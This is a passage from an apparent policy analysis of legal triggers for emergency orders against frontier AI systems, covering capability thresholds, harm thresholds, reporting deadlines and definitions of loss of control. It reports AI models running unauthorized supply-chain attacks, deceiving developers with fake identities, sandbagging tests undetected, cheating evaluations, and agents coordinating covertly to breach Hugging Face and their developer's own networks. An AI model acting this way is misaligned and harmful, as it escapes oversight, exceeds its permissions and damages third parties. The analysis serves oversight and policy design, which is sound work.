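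Chinese companies already have to assess a model for 31 kinds of risk, including discrimination and unreliable service, before offering it to the public. Zhang and colleagues would add tests for catastrophic risks and require a safety policy with several thresholds above the model's current abilities, so that the company has a plan before the model reaches them. There is some precedent in a February 2024 draft of the Chinese standard, which told developers to pay attention to models that might copy themselves, write malware or help make biological weapons.

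The proposal puts suspending "critically dangerous" models in the response phase, after an emergency has begun. So when a model crosses a threshold, that is usually a reason for the developer to carry out its plan, and an emergency order becomes necessary if the developer has no plan, ignores the one it has or finds that it doesn't work. That could easily happen while the plans are voluntary. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks, but eight failed to do so, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

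A law would also have to deal with uncertain results. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. This was a sensible precaution for a company, but a statute that let a minister suspend a model whenever nobody could rule out a dangerous capability would apply to almost any new model whose testing was incomplete.

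### The European Union's power to restrict a model

The EU AI Act contains the closest thing to a capability trigger now in force. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026 and work in stages.

Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The panel needs "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", and it must explain the facts and its reasoning. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, for the evaluation.

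Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the developer reduce the risk if the evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". It can also request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The word "substantiated" suggests that the Commission needs more than a suspicion. A well-designed test would be good evidence, though the Act does not require a particular score.

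Article 93 requires "serious and substantiated concern" for a request to reduce a risk, but a request to restrict or recall a model only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article requires less evidence for the harsher measure. A court would probably expect at least as much evidence before a recall, but anyone who copies this text into another law should apply the "serious and substantiated concern" standard to both kinds of request.

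These powers differ from an emergency order mainly in being slower and weaker. None of the three articles sets a deadline for getting from an alert to a restriction. The Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and accept binding commitments instead. A developer that refuses a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the model can keep running in the meantime. In the Heron case, it seems very unlikely that the panel could have written its alert and the Commission could have gotten access to the model, tested it and made its request within eleven days.

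The EU has an advantage in its voluntary code of practice, which a new emergency law could use. Zhang and colleagues explain that developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. It commits them to define risk levels by what their models can measurably do, including at least one level that current models have not reached, and to estimate when their models will reach it. An authority with these estimates can prepare its tests before such a model arrives.

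### Thresholds as evidence in ControlAI's draft

ControlAI, the British campaign group that also supported Sobel's amendment, gives test scores a different role in its draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The bill's main purpose is to ban superintelligent AI, but it also covers four "precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing weapons and other high-risk technology.

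Ministers would prescribe precautions to stop developers from materially improving these skills. They could also prescribe tests and thresholds to be treated as "evidence (but not conclusive evidence)" that an improvement is material. An improvement would be material if an expert, looking at all the evidence reasonably available, would see a meaningful increase in the skill. A company with a high score could therefore argue that the test was faulty, and officials could use other evidence against a company with a low score.

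This rule about evidence is part of the system of precautions and does not apply to the emergency power. To use that power, the Home Secretary must reasonably believe that a precursor skill "has reached, or is approaching" a level that poses a material risk to the security of the United Kingdom, and that an order is necessary to prevent or reduce the risk. The draft does not require a test result, an incident or any breach of the law by the company. An order could last six months and be renewed if the conditions still applied and the minister gave Parliament reasons.

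Of the powers discussed so far, this one could be used earliest. Unlike Sobel's amendment, it would cover a model still in training. But "approaching" is a very loose word for an emergency power, since every frontier model is approaching a higher level of cyber skill than the one before. ControlAI partly makes up for this by requiring the minister to state the evidence for an order and to consider how severe and imminent the risk is, and whether a milder measure would be enough. The power would be better if it left out "approaching" and let the minister act on reasonable belief that the model has reached the dangerous level.

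### What a threshold law would have done about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has released a model that crossed its highest cyber threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model at the "High" level. At the "Critical" level, the company must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

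In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, was Critical in cybersecurity. It confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), which gives two ways for a model to reach that level. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks for them, all without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack against well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

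The evidence came from standard tests and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In the expert assessments, Astra also broke out of a browser's protections and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

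OpenAI released the model on 3 September, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Everyone else got a version with extra safeguards, which might also block legitimate tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

Suppose a law had required the minister to suspend public access to any model at the Critical level, no matter how good its safeguards were. The public would never have received Astra, even with its restrictions, and companies that wanted to use it to find flaws in their own software would have lost it too.

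The suspension would also have been hard to end. Astra would still be able to find flaws after OpenAI improved its safeguards, so it would still meet a trigger based only on capability. The invented death count has the same defect.

At the same time, the order would have missed part of the danger, because suspending public access doesn't restrict how a developer uses a model internally. The July attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test at OpenAI, which later concluded that the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented the attack. A model can evidently be more dangerous inside the company than on sale, so a capability trigger should cover internal use.

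If the law had said "may" instead of "must", the minister would have had two days between the announcement and the release to judge the safeguards. The published evidence was mixed. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving prohibited cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can keep trying after a refusal, but would also have to get past OpenAI's separate detection systems. A government can't check all this in two days unless it has already been testing the model.

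The law would also need its own definition of the dangerous level. If it relied on OpenAI's label, OpenAI would effectively decide when the government could act, and a competitor could avoid the trigger by defining its levels differently. OpenAI's wording would also cause trouble in court, where a lawyer would certainly ask whether the company's published examples, which concern browser software and an operating system, amount to "many" systems.

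These problems suggest a trigger that combines capability with inadequate safeguards:

> The Minister may order the developer of an AI system to restrict it, including its use inside the company, if an independent evaluation has found that the system can carry out a grave cyberattack without human help and the Minister has reasonable grounds to believe that the system's safeguards would not prevent such an attack.

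In the Heron case, the laboratory's report would satisfy the capability condition on 1 March. On 9 March, Northlake's warning that a customer was using Heron to probe a grid would give the minister good grounds to doubt the safeguards. The minister could act that day, even if the customer had not yet broken in. Rival models that grid operators use under strict controls could stay available, and Northlake could get the order lifted by fixing its safeguards. A stricter version of this rule would make the developer prove the safeguards work.

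The combined trigger also addresses the common objection that a capability is not a harm. A government that knows a model can cause harm, and that little would prevent it, does not have to wait for the harm to happen, even though most owners of dangerous tools never hurt anyone. The number of false alarms would also depend on how rare real emergencies are.

### What a test of the bare model can prove

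Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do without them. This is the right way to test the capability condition, because safeguards can fail and someone who steals the weights can remove them. But the results are much weaker evidence of the risk from the product that customers use.

On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from a test of this kind (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). AISI built a simulated company network with modern defences and told the models to take control of its research section, without planting a route. GPT-6 Astra and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The newer version typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing. This is strong evidence that the two Astra models can attack a protected target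 when given only a general goal.

But the network had no security staff to notice the intrusion, and AISI had turned off one of the usual Windows protections for technical reasons. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models an easier starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organizations on security, called the result a significant step up. According to Help Net Security, he also warned that it did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organization.

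A minister could reasonably rely on this result to show that Astra has a dangerous capability. To restrict the version on sale, the minister would also need tests with the safeguards switched on.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Before Astra's release, AISI ran another test that measured the model's behaviour more than its skill. The model had to solve difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. It could either solve the challenge or target outside software that was not part of the task.

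GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on the outside software supply chain in 29.2% of its attempts, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented fake identities to deceive developers and slipped harmful code into their projects. The safeguards against cyber misuse were switched off for these runs, which took place in a simulation, so no real system was harmed.

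OpenAI's own test gave the opposite result. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a cybersecurity test and planted a shortcut that a model could use only by attacking the surrounding test equipment. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the equipment in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. A law would have treated Astra as the more dangerous model if it relied on AISI's test, and Sol if it relied on OpenAI's. OpenAI acknowledges that its test covers only two planted services and provides limited evidence about other tasks.

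Laws should distinguish between these two kinds of result. If a model is highly skilled at cyberattacks, the government has a reason to control who can use it. If the model tends to attack things outside its task, the government has a reason to limit its internet access and its freedom to act alone, even when every customer is honest. A shutdown could be justified when a model has both the skill and the tendency and the developer cannot contain it.

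### Models that recognize a test

Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that Astra mentioned it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the highest. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

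When the test measures capability, the problem affects low scores more than high ones, because a model cannot fake a successful break-in but might hide its ability to carry one out. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitoring, the model underperformed on tests without being detected. A low score therefore cannot be conclusive, although this result doesn't show that Astra underperforms on its own initiative.

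Tests of behaviour can understate or overstate the danger. A model might behave well because it suspects it is being watched, or attack a target because it believes the target is fake. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was a simulation, and AISI does not yet know how much this influenced Astra's actions. But a model that mistakes a real environment for a simulation can still be dangerous. In earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going outside their task.

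A statute can treat a high score on a dangerous-capability test as evidence for an emergency order without treating a low score as a defence against one. If a model passes its tests but later does something dangerous, officials should be able to act on other evidence.

### How the scoring changes the result

A test's result can depend as much on its conditions as on the model. The OpenAI system card reports that Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in 60 of 499 samples of AISI's test, or 12%, when the instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits. When AISI made the prohibition more explicit, the figure fell to 2 of 500, or 0.4%. If a law had set the threshold at 10%, the wording of the instructions would have determined whether the minister could act.

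The 12% figure is also well below the 29.2% in AISI's September result. The two reports may have counted different things, but a 20% threshold would fall between them, so lawyers for each side could cite the figure that supports their case.

AISI has found two more sources of variation. Evaluators usually limit how much computing power a model can use in a test, and raising the limit changes how capable the model appears. AISI also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. If a model gets the right answer by breaking into the test software, an evaluator can count the run as a success, count it as a failure or leave it out, and each choice may produce a different score. Counting it as a failure would make especially little sense if the law is meant to detect models that are good at breaking into computer systems.

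The best way to address these problems is to publish the test method before anyone runs the test. The regulator should specify the instructions, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the treatment of cheating, and report how much the result changes when these vary. It will also need to update the method often, as OpenAI did when it suspected that a test's answers had leaked into the training data. The need for frequent updates is a good reason to put the threat model in the statute and leave the exact score to regulations.

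ControlAI's phrase "but not conclusive evidence" would be useful for test results. If a single score decided the matter, the developer and the government would dispute every detail of the scoring. As one piece of evidence, a score can still support an order, and the authority issuing it would have to explain why it trusts the result.

### Would developers stop testing?

A developer that expects a bad test result to lead to a shutdown has a reason to avoid or play down such a result. It might skip the test, give the model too little computing power to succeed, or keep describing a worrying result as preliminary. OpenAI voluntarily announced that Astra was Critical, but it might have been much less forthcoming if the announcement had automatically led to a suspension.

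Lieu's bill avoids this problem by excluding tests, but that also excludes the earliest evidence. Requiring the tests by law would be better. Zhang and colleagues would make registration in China depend partly on passing tests for catastrophic risk, so a company that refused to test could not offer its model to the public. A company could still comply with a duty to test but do it badly, and Zhang and colleagues admit that a system based on companies checking themselves can lead to underreporting.

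Independent testers have less reason than the company to test a model badly, but they need enough time and computing power to test it well. ControlAI's draft would let government inspectors, or experts they appoint, test a model on the company's premises. The inspectors could stop the company from watching the test or keeping the detailed results, which would make it harder to train the next model to pass. But this secrecy would make an emergency order harder to challenge. The draft requires the minister to state the evidence for an order, yet it allows only general conclusions from these tests to be disclosed. At least a judge should be able to see the full results.

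A trigger that takes safeguards into account would encourage honest reporting more than protection from prosecution would. ControlAI's draft would require rules to ensure that fear of prosecution does not deter anyone from reporting an accidental result, as long as the company had taken the prescribed precautions. But the company could still lose a great deal of money if its main product went offline. If the trigger took safeguards into account, the company could report a dangerous capability and keep its model available by showing that it has the danger under control.

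Compulsory testing has its own risks. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack in that incident. In October it said it had tightened its test security but still had work to do. A law that requires more of these tests should also set security standards for the laboratories that run them, including the government's own.

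## How much harm should a serious incident have to cause?

The AI Kill Switch Act would permit an emergency order after an AI system's unintended conduct has killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage. The thresholds in California's and New York's laws are much higher, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. But those laws only require the developer to report what happened and don't permit an emergency order.

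This is backwards. A report takes a company some staff time, while a shutdown could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars, so a law should require reports after fairly minor events and reserve orders for grave ones. The state laws set lower thresholds for some kinds of incident, but they attach other conditions to them.

### What the state laws count

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report:

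- Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized changes or copying, that results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialized.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception by a model against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

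The large figures appear only in the definition of catastrophic risk, a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

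Under these conditions, a cyberattack probably would not count if a criminal directed the model through every step, however many people it killed, because the model would not have acted without supervision. The Heron blackout could be excluded for the same reason, and also because it killed only 31 people, although another 20 serious injuries would bring the total above 50. The word "foreseeable" could also let a developer argue that a disaster nobody had imagined was not a catastrophic risk that materialized.

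According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill's drafters limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm" while the bill was before the legislature. As a result, the law covers fewer near misses than the earlier version of the bill did.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed in a similar way. In the original 2025 wording, published by the New York State Senate, a safety incident had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so an event that hurt nobody could qualify. The 2026 rewrite (New York State Senate, 2026) replaced this with California's four categories and figures. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, with definitions and thresholds that closely track those of the other two states, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

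According to the California Assembly, a committee amendment would have required developers to disclose whether they could still shut down a model in a critical incident. California's enacted law contains no such requirement. New York forbids large developers to operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which mainly identifies the company and its owners. The penalty, which is not tied to incidents, is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

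The EU AI Act sets a much lower threshold. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, and there is no minimum figure for damage. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report these incidents "without undue delay". A serious incident does not automatically lead to a restriction, but it would be good evidence if the Commission wanted to use its powers under Article 93.

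### What a number does well

A judge reviewing an order under Lieu's bill could look at death certificates and insurance claims instead of having to evaluate an official's prediction. A developer could check the same records to see whether an order was possible.

A harm threshold would also make it difficult for a government to use an emergency power as a pretext. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic would have failed such a test because it relied on a reported weakness in Fable's safeguards rather than on any deaths or losses. But if the weakness was as serious as the government claimed, the fact that the order would have failed is a reason to distrust the test.

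Financial harm is harder to measure than deaths. Lieu uses the phrase "economic damages" without defining it. The California and New York laws count only damage to property or loss of it, and exclude any fall in the value of shares. Lieu should copy this exclusion, because without it a 0.01% fall in the share price of a company worth $1 trillion would be a $100 million loss, which the government could try to cite as the harm.

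This part of the trigger should also cover injuries. Under the current draft, an accident that killed nine people and seriously injured 500 would qualify only if it also caused enough economic damage.

### An incident that grows over four days

Suppose Northlake, the invented company behind Heron, also sells Osprey, an AI agent that installs software updates at container ports with little supervision. Osprey is large enough for all the laws to cover it. On Monday morning it installs a faulty update at one port and the cranes stop. By midnight the port and its customers have lost $5 million, and the fault has spread to a second port. Total losses reach $35 million by the end of Tuesday, $90 million by Wednesday and $150 million by Thursday, when Northlake removes the update.

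Nobody was hurt. Osprey was working on its assigned task throughout, so it did not clearly pursue an unintended goal. Pursuing one would be a separate ground for an order under Lieu's bill.

| Text | When it would first apply | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Early Thursday, when losses reach $100 million | A report and an emergency order |
| British shutdown amendments | Probably Monday night or Tuesday, once the spread makes large-scale disruption reasonably likely | An emergency order |
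| EU AI Act | Monday or Tuesday, depending on how much damage is "serious" | A report |
| SB 53, the RAISE Act and, if its definitions match, SB 315 | Never | Nothing |

If losses rose evenly during Thursday, they would reach $100 million at about 4 a.m. An order at that moment could prevent at most $50 million in losses, a third of the total. In practice the Secretary would act later, because nobody adds up the losses of several ports and their customers hour by hour.

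The state laws would not apply even if the losses reached $2 billion, because a faulty update is neither a cyberattack nor a crime, and Osprey did not evade anyone's control. This is a strange result for a reporting law, since the government would surely want to know why several ports had stopped working.

Congress could lower the figure. At $20 million, the Secretary could act at about noon on Tuesday and prevent up to $130 million in losses. But ordinary software failures can also cost $20 million, and the government does not need an emergency power over each of them. Any fixed amount involves this trade-off, and even with a low one, the Secretary cannot act until somebody has lost money.

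### Proving that the AI caused the damage

Suppose the ports' backup systems would have restored the cranes within hours, but engineers had neglected the backups. Northlake could argue that Osprey caused only $60 million of the damage and that bad maintenance caused the other $90 million. Under Lieu's bill, the AI system's conduct must "cause" the required damage, so this argument might defeat the order.

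Laws differ in how they word the link between the system and the harm. In California and New York, the model need only "materially contribute" to the harm, so Osprey would not have to be the only cause. The same laws exclude harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not contribute materially. They also exclude risks from information that is available elsewhere in a similar form. A developer whose model told a terrorist something from a public textbook could rely on that exclusion, but the government and the developer might disagree about whether the model had only repeated the textbook or had made it easier to use.

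New York's law also preserves a developer's right to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible. This is fair in a lawsuit about a penalty, where the parties have months to examine the evidence. But having to settle the question before issuing an order would seriously hinder the government. The best evidence about Osprey's role would be in Northlake's logs, and the ports might not know that they all used the same agent.

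An emergency statute should therefore use "materially contributed" instead of "caused", and leave the division of blame to the later review. If neglected backups turn out to have caused most of the losses, the ports can bear most of the cost, but stopping Osprey on Tuesday would still have kept the fault from spreading.

### Small harms with one cause

A harm threshold works best for a single disaster in one place, but software does the same thing in many places at once. Suppose an AI agent steals $2,000 from each of 600,000 people. The total is $1.2 billion, and theft without human supervision is on California's list. But California requires the damage to arise from "a single incident", and the developer could reasonably argue that there were 600,000 small ones. Lieu's bill refers instead to "an occurrence" of harmful conduct, which allows the same argument.

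Small harms are also harder to notice. Each victim might call their own bank, and no bank would see more than a fraction of the thefts. A statute could solve the legal problem by adding together all the harm from the same fault in the same system over a period such as 30 days. Someone would still have to notice that the incidents share a cause, and the developer will usually be in the best position to do this.

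### Counting broken safety claims instead of casualties

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a definition of an incident that doesn't depend on harm. Before releasing a frontier system to the public, its developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would be an incident, and the developer would have to report it immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it.

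A developer's safety argument starts with a general claim, such as that the system does not pose an unacceptable cyber threat. More specific claims support it, and each needs evidence. For example, a developer might claim that the system cannot help a technically skilled person who is not a security expert to find and exploit software flaws. The evidence could be an uplift study in which novices did no better with the system than without it. If the developer later discovered that the system was coaching a criminal through an attack on an electricity substation, the claim would be false and the developer would have to report it, even if the attack did not cut off any power.

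Ortega takes this approach from industries that already treat precursors to harm as incidents. In 2024, a company reported to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that part of a plant's containment, which helps stop radiation from escaping after a meltdown, had been out of service for eight hours. There was no sign of a meltdown. Laboratories must also report the escape of certain genetically engineered organisms, even if nobody comes close to falling ill.

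Ortega considers his definition clearer than the one used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD definition covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. Staff at an AI company might see that someone was about to use their system against a water treatment plant but not know whether the attack could plausibly succeed, especially if no water engineer was on call. Under Ortega's proposal, they would compare the event with claims they had already written down. That should be quicker, though he admits some cases would still be difficult.

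In the Osprey example, suppose Northlake had claimed before release that a faulty update could not spread from one port to another. The claim would have failed on Monday night, after $5 million in losses. If Northlake had noticed at once, the government would have known by Tuesday night at the latest, more than a day before losses reached $100 million.

The proposal covers only publicly available systems, so it would not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. It also gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible, since fewer events would count as incidents if a document made fewer claims. Ortega suggests that a government body could review each document before release and insist on general claims such as "this AI system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk". This would probably work for reports, because almost any serious attack would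 weaken such a general claim.

### Too sensitive for a shutdown

Ortega's definition would be far too sensitive as a trigger for emergency orders. A claim that safeguards are robust becomes a little weaker whenever a researcher finds a new jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past them. Ortega does not specify how much evidence should be required to show that an event has weakened a claim. A government that could shut down a model after any such event would have nearly permanent power over every developer.

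Ortega does not propose this. He expects that many incidents will need no immediate containment, and nobody switches the model off in his worked example. In it, a criminal uses an AI system to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. This counts as an incident because the developer had claimed that its safeguards would resist jailbreaks. The developer blocks the devices linked to the criminal and calls the government six hours after discovering the attack. Officials warn the grid and pass the criminal's details to the police. Twenty days after the report, the agency starts a full investigation. It finds the jailbreak the criminal used and requires developers to test their systems against similar ones.

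That response is sensible and much better than cutting off everyone who uses the model. But the government might need to issue an order if the developer could not block the jailbreak and the criminal kept coming back with new accounts. It would then be acting because an essential safeguard had failed and the developer could not replace it. A weakened claim would be only the first sign of this.

Like a trigger based on OpenAI's own danger levels, this trigger would depend on what the developer chose to write. A careful company that made 200 precise claims would risk more orders than a careless one that made five vague claims. Legislators can accept that problem for a reporting duty, where the extra burden is small, but they should write the trigger for an order themselves.

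### Why a 15-day report is too late

Suppose Northlake had not removed the faulty update on Thursday, the ports had kept losing $60 million a day, and Northlake had learned at 4 a.m. that losses had reached $100 million. The table shows how much more the ports would have lost before a report was due, with the deadline running from 4 a.m.

| Deadline | Where it appears | Further losses before the report is due |
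|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Ortega's proposal; the state laws, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $60 million |
| 72 hours | New York and Illinois | $180 million |
| Seven days | H.R. 9477, another bill in the US House | $420 million |
| 15 days | AI Kill Switch Act; California | $900 million |

With a 15-day deadline, total losses would reach $1 billion on the day the report was due. The Secretary could issue an order before receiving the report, and would certainly hear on the news that ports had closed. But the Secretary would need to know that Osprey connected the closures, and the news might not reveal that.

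Past emergencies unfolded much faster than these deadlines allow for. According to Ortega, American officials closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center in 2001. The authorities evacuated the nearest town 36 hours after the Chernobyl disaster began, and Pennsylvania's governor announced a partial evacuation about 56 hours after the meltdown at Three Mile Island. People have criticized both evacuations as too slow, yet a report filed at a 72-hour deadline would have come even later. American nuclear plants now have between one and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on its severity.

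California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company could investigate for weeks before deciding that it had discovered one. New York deals with this better. Its 72-hour period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to establish a "reasonable belief" that one has, according to the codified text in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026). Illinois also requires a report within 72 hours, to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

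The 24-hour reporting rule in California and New York applies only when an event already counts as a critical safety incident, which usually means that somebody has been hurt. When Northlake found a customer using Heron to probe the power grid on 9 March, the danger was imminent, but no critical safety incident had occurred, so neither law would have required a report that day. The state might learn of near misses inside a company even more slowly, because large developers normally send summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally only once every three months.

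A law that relies on reports to trigger emergency orders should require a short first notice within 24 hours, or sooner if lives are at risk. This requirement should cover near misses as well as harm. Developers would not need to know the full cause before giving notice, since California and New York already let them amend a report later.

The fines would have to rise as well. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report an incident. New York can fine one up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, and Illinois has the same maximum fines as New York, according to Carahsoft, a company that supplies technology to governments. These amounts may be enough when a report leads only to paperwork. But if a report could lead to a shutdown, a company might find it cheaper to stay silent and pay the fine, since even the smallest company that California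 or New York could fine earns $1 million in less than a day.

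## When has control over a system been lost?

A law could let the government act before anyone dies or loses money by making loss of control a separate trigger. The law would have to define loss of control, and researchers have not agreed on a definition. In a 2025 report on such emergencies for the research organization RAND, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. They want governments and developers to agree on a definition and on criteria for detecting it.

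### Three definitions

Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act defines loss of control by the system's goal, which must be one that its developer or operator did not intend. Somani and colleagues instead define it as a situation where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the London think tank that proposed emergency powers for Britain, has tried to detect early signs of such cases. In *Scheming in the wild*, its researchers Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) study scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what a system's developer or deployer wants. They treat scheming as one route to loss of control, a term they reserve for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

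The same event can meet one of these definitions but not another. If an AI agent openly ignores an instruction and its owner switches it off a minute later, the event may well meet Lieu's definition, but it would not meet Somani's, because oversight worked. The agent also would not have been scheming, since it hid nothing.

Nobody can observe a goal directly, so officials would have to infer it from what the system did. The table breaks the definitions into conduct an investigator could look for.

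| Conduct | AI Kill Switch Act | Somani and colleagues | Shaffer Shane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disobeying an instruction | An example of loss of control if the setting is high-stakes | Relevant if oversight fails as a result | Misalignment, but scheming only if covert |
| Interfering with shutdown | Enough by itself | Self-preservation is a warning sign | No separate category |
| Concealment | Enough by itself if the system hides from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Deception is a warning sign | Essential to scheming |
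| Unauthorized spread | No specific mention, apart from a system obtaining its own weights | Self-copying is a warning sign | Self-copying is related to scheming |
| Failed correction | Not required | Central to the definition | Only in the gravest cases |

Lieu does not require that an attempt to correct the system has failed, so the Secretary could issue an order about a system that its developer had already brought under control. Because the order must be proportionate, however, it might not be able to require much.

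Other researchers divide loss of control into grades. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses three severity classes to keep the response proportionate. Lieu's bill has a single category for everything from a chatbot that doesn't follow instructions to a system that nobody can stop.

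### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good case for testing these definitions because OpenAI and outside investigators have published detailed accounts. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Most of the agents behind the attack ran on a research model that it did not intend to release, and the test lacked many of the safeguards on OpenAI's public products.

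OpenAI's account begins two months before the attack:

- **12 May to 26 June.** During training, an agent left a message for other agents on an internal software service. Agents later used the service to communicate and to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who handled a fault in July did not know about the message board.
- **4 to 8 July.** Heavy activity by the agents crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July agents had regained internet access and started a new message board.
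- **9 and 10 July.** An agent broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. Another found Hugging Face login credentials that were publicly exposed online and shared them.
- **11 to 13 July.** Agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems and spread through them. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach, a blogger who summarized the company's timeline.
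- **13 to 19 July.** Agents turned to OpenAI's own networks and gained full administrator access to a research cluster.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- **19 to 21 July.** A security alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the test runs. On 20 July it connected its agents to the attack, and on 21 July it said so publicly.
- **26 August.** OpenAI and the research organization METR published separate reports.

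Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. At that point, the company had told law enforcement but did not know which model was behind the attack. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

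About 1,200 agents used the new message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had already found a way to produce answers that would have passed the test, but they wrongly assumed the scoring system would also check their methods. METR concludes that they joined the attack mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

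METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, largely with AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. The investigators have strong evidence of how the agents behaved during the attack because they saw the agents' messages and reasoning, but they did not check OpenAI's account of the earlier warnings or of the later break-in to its systems.

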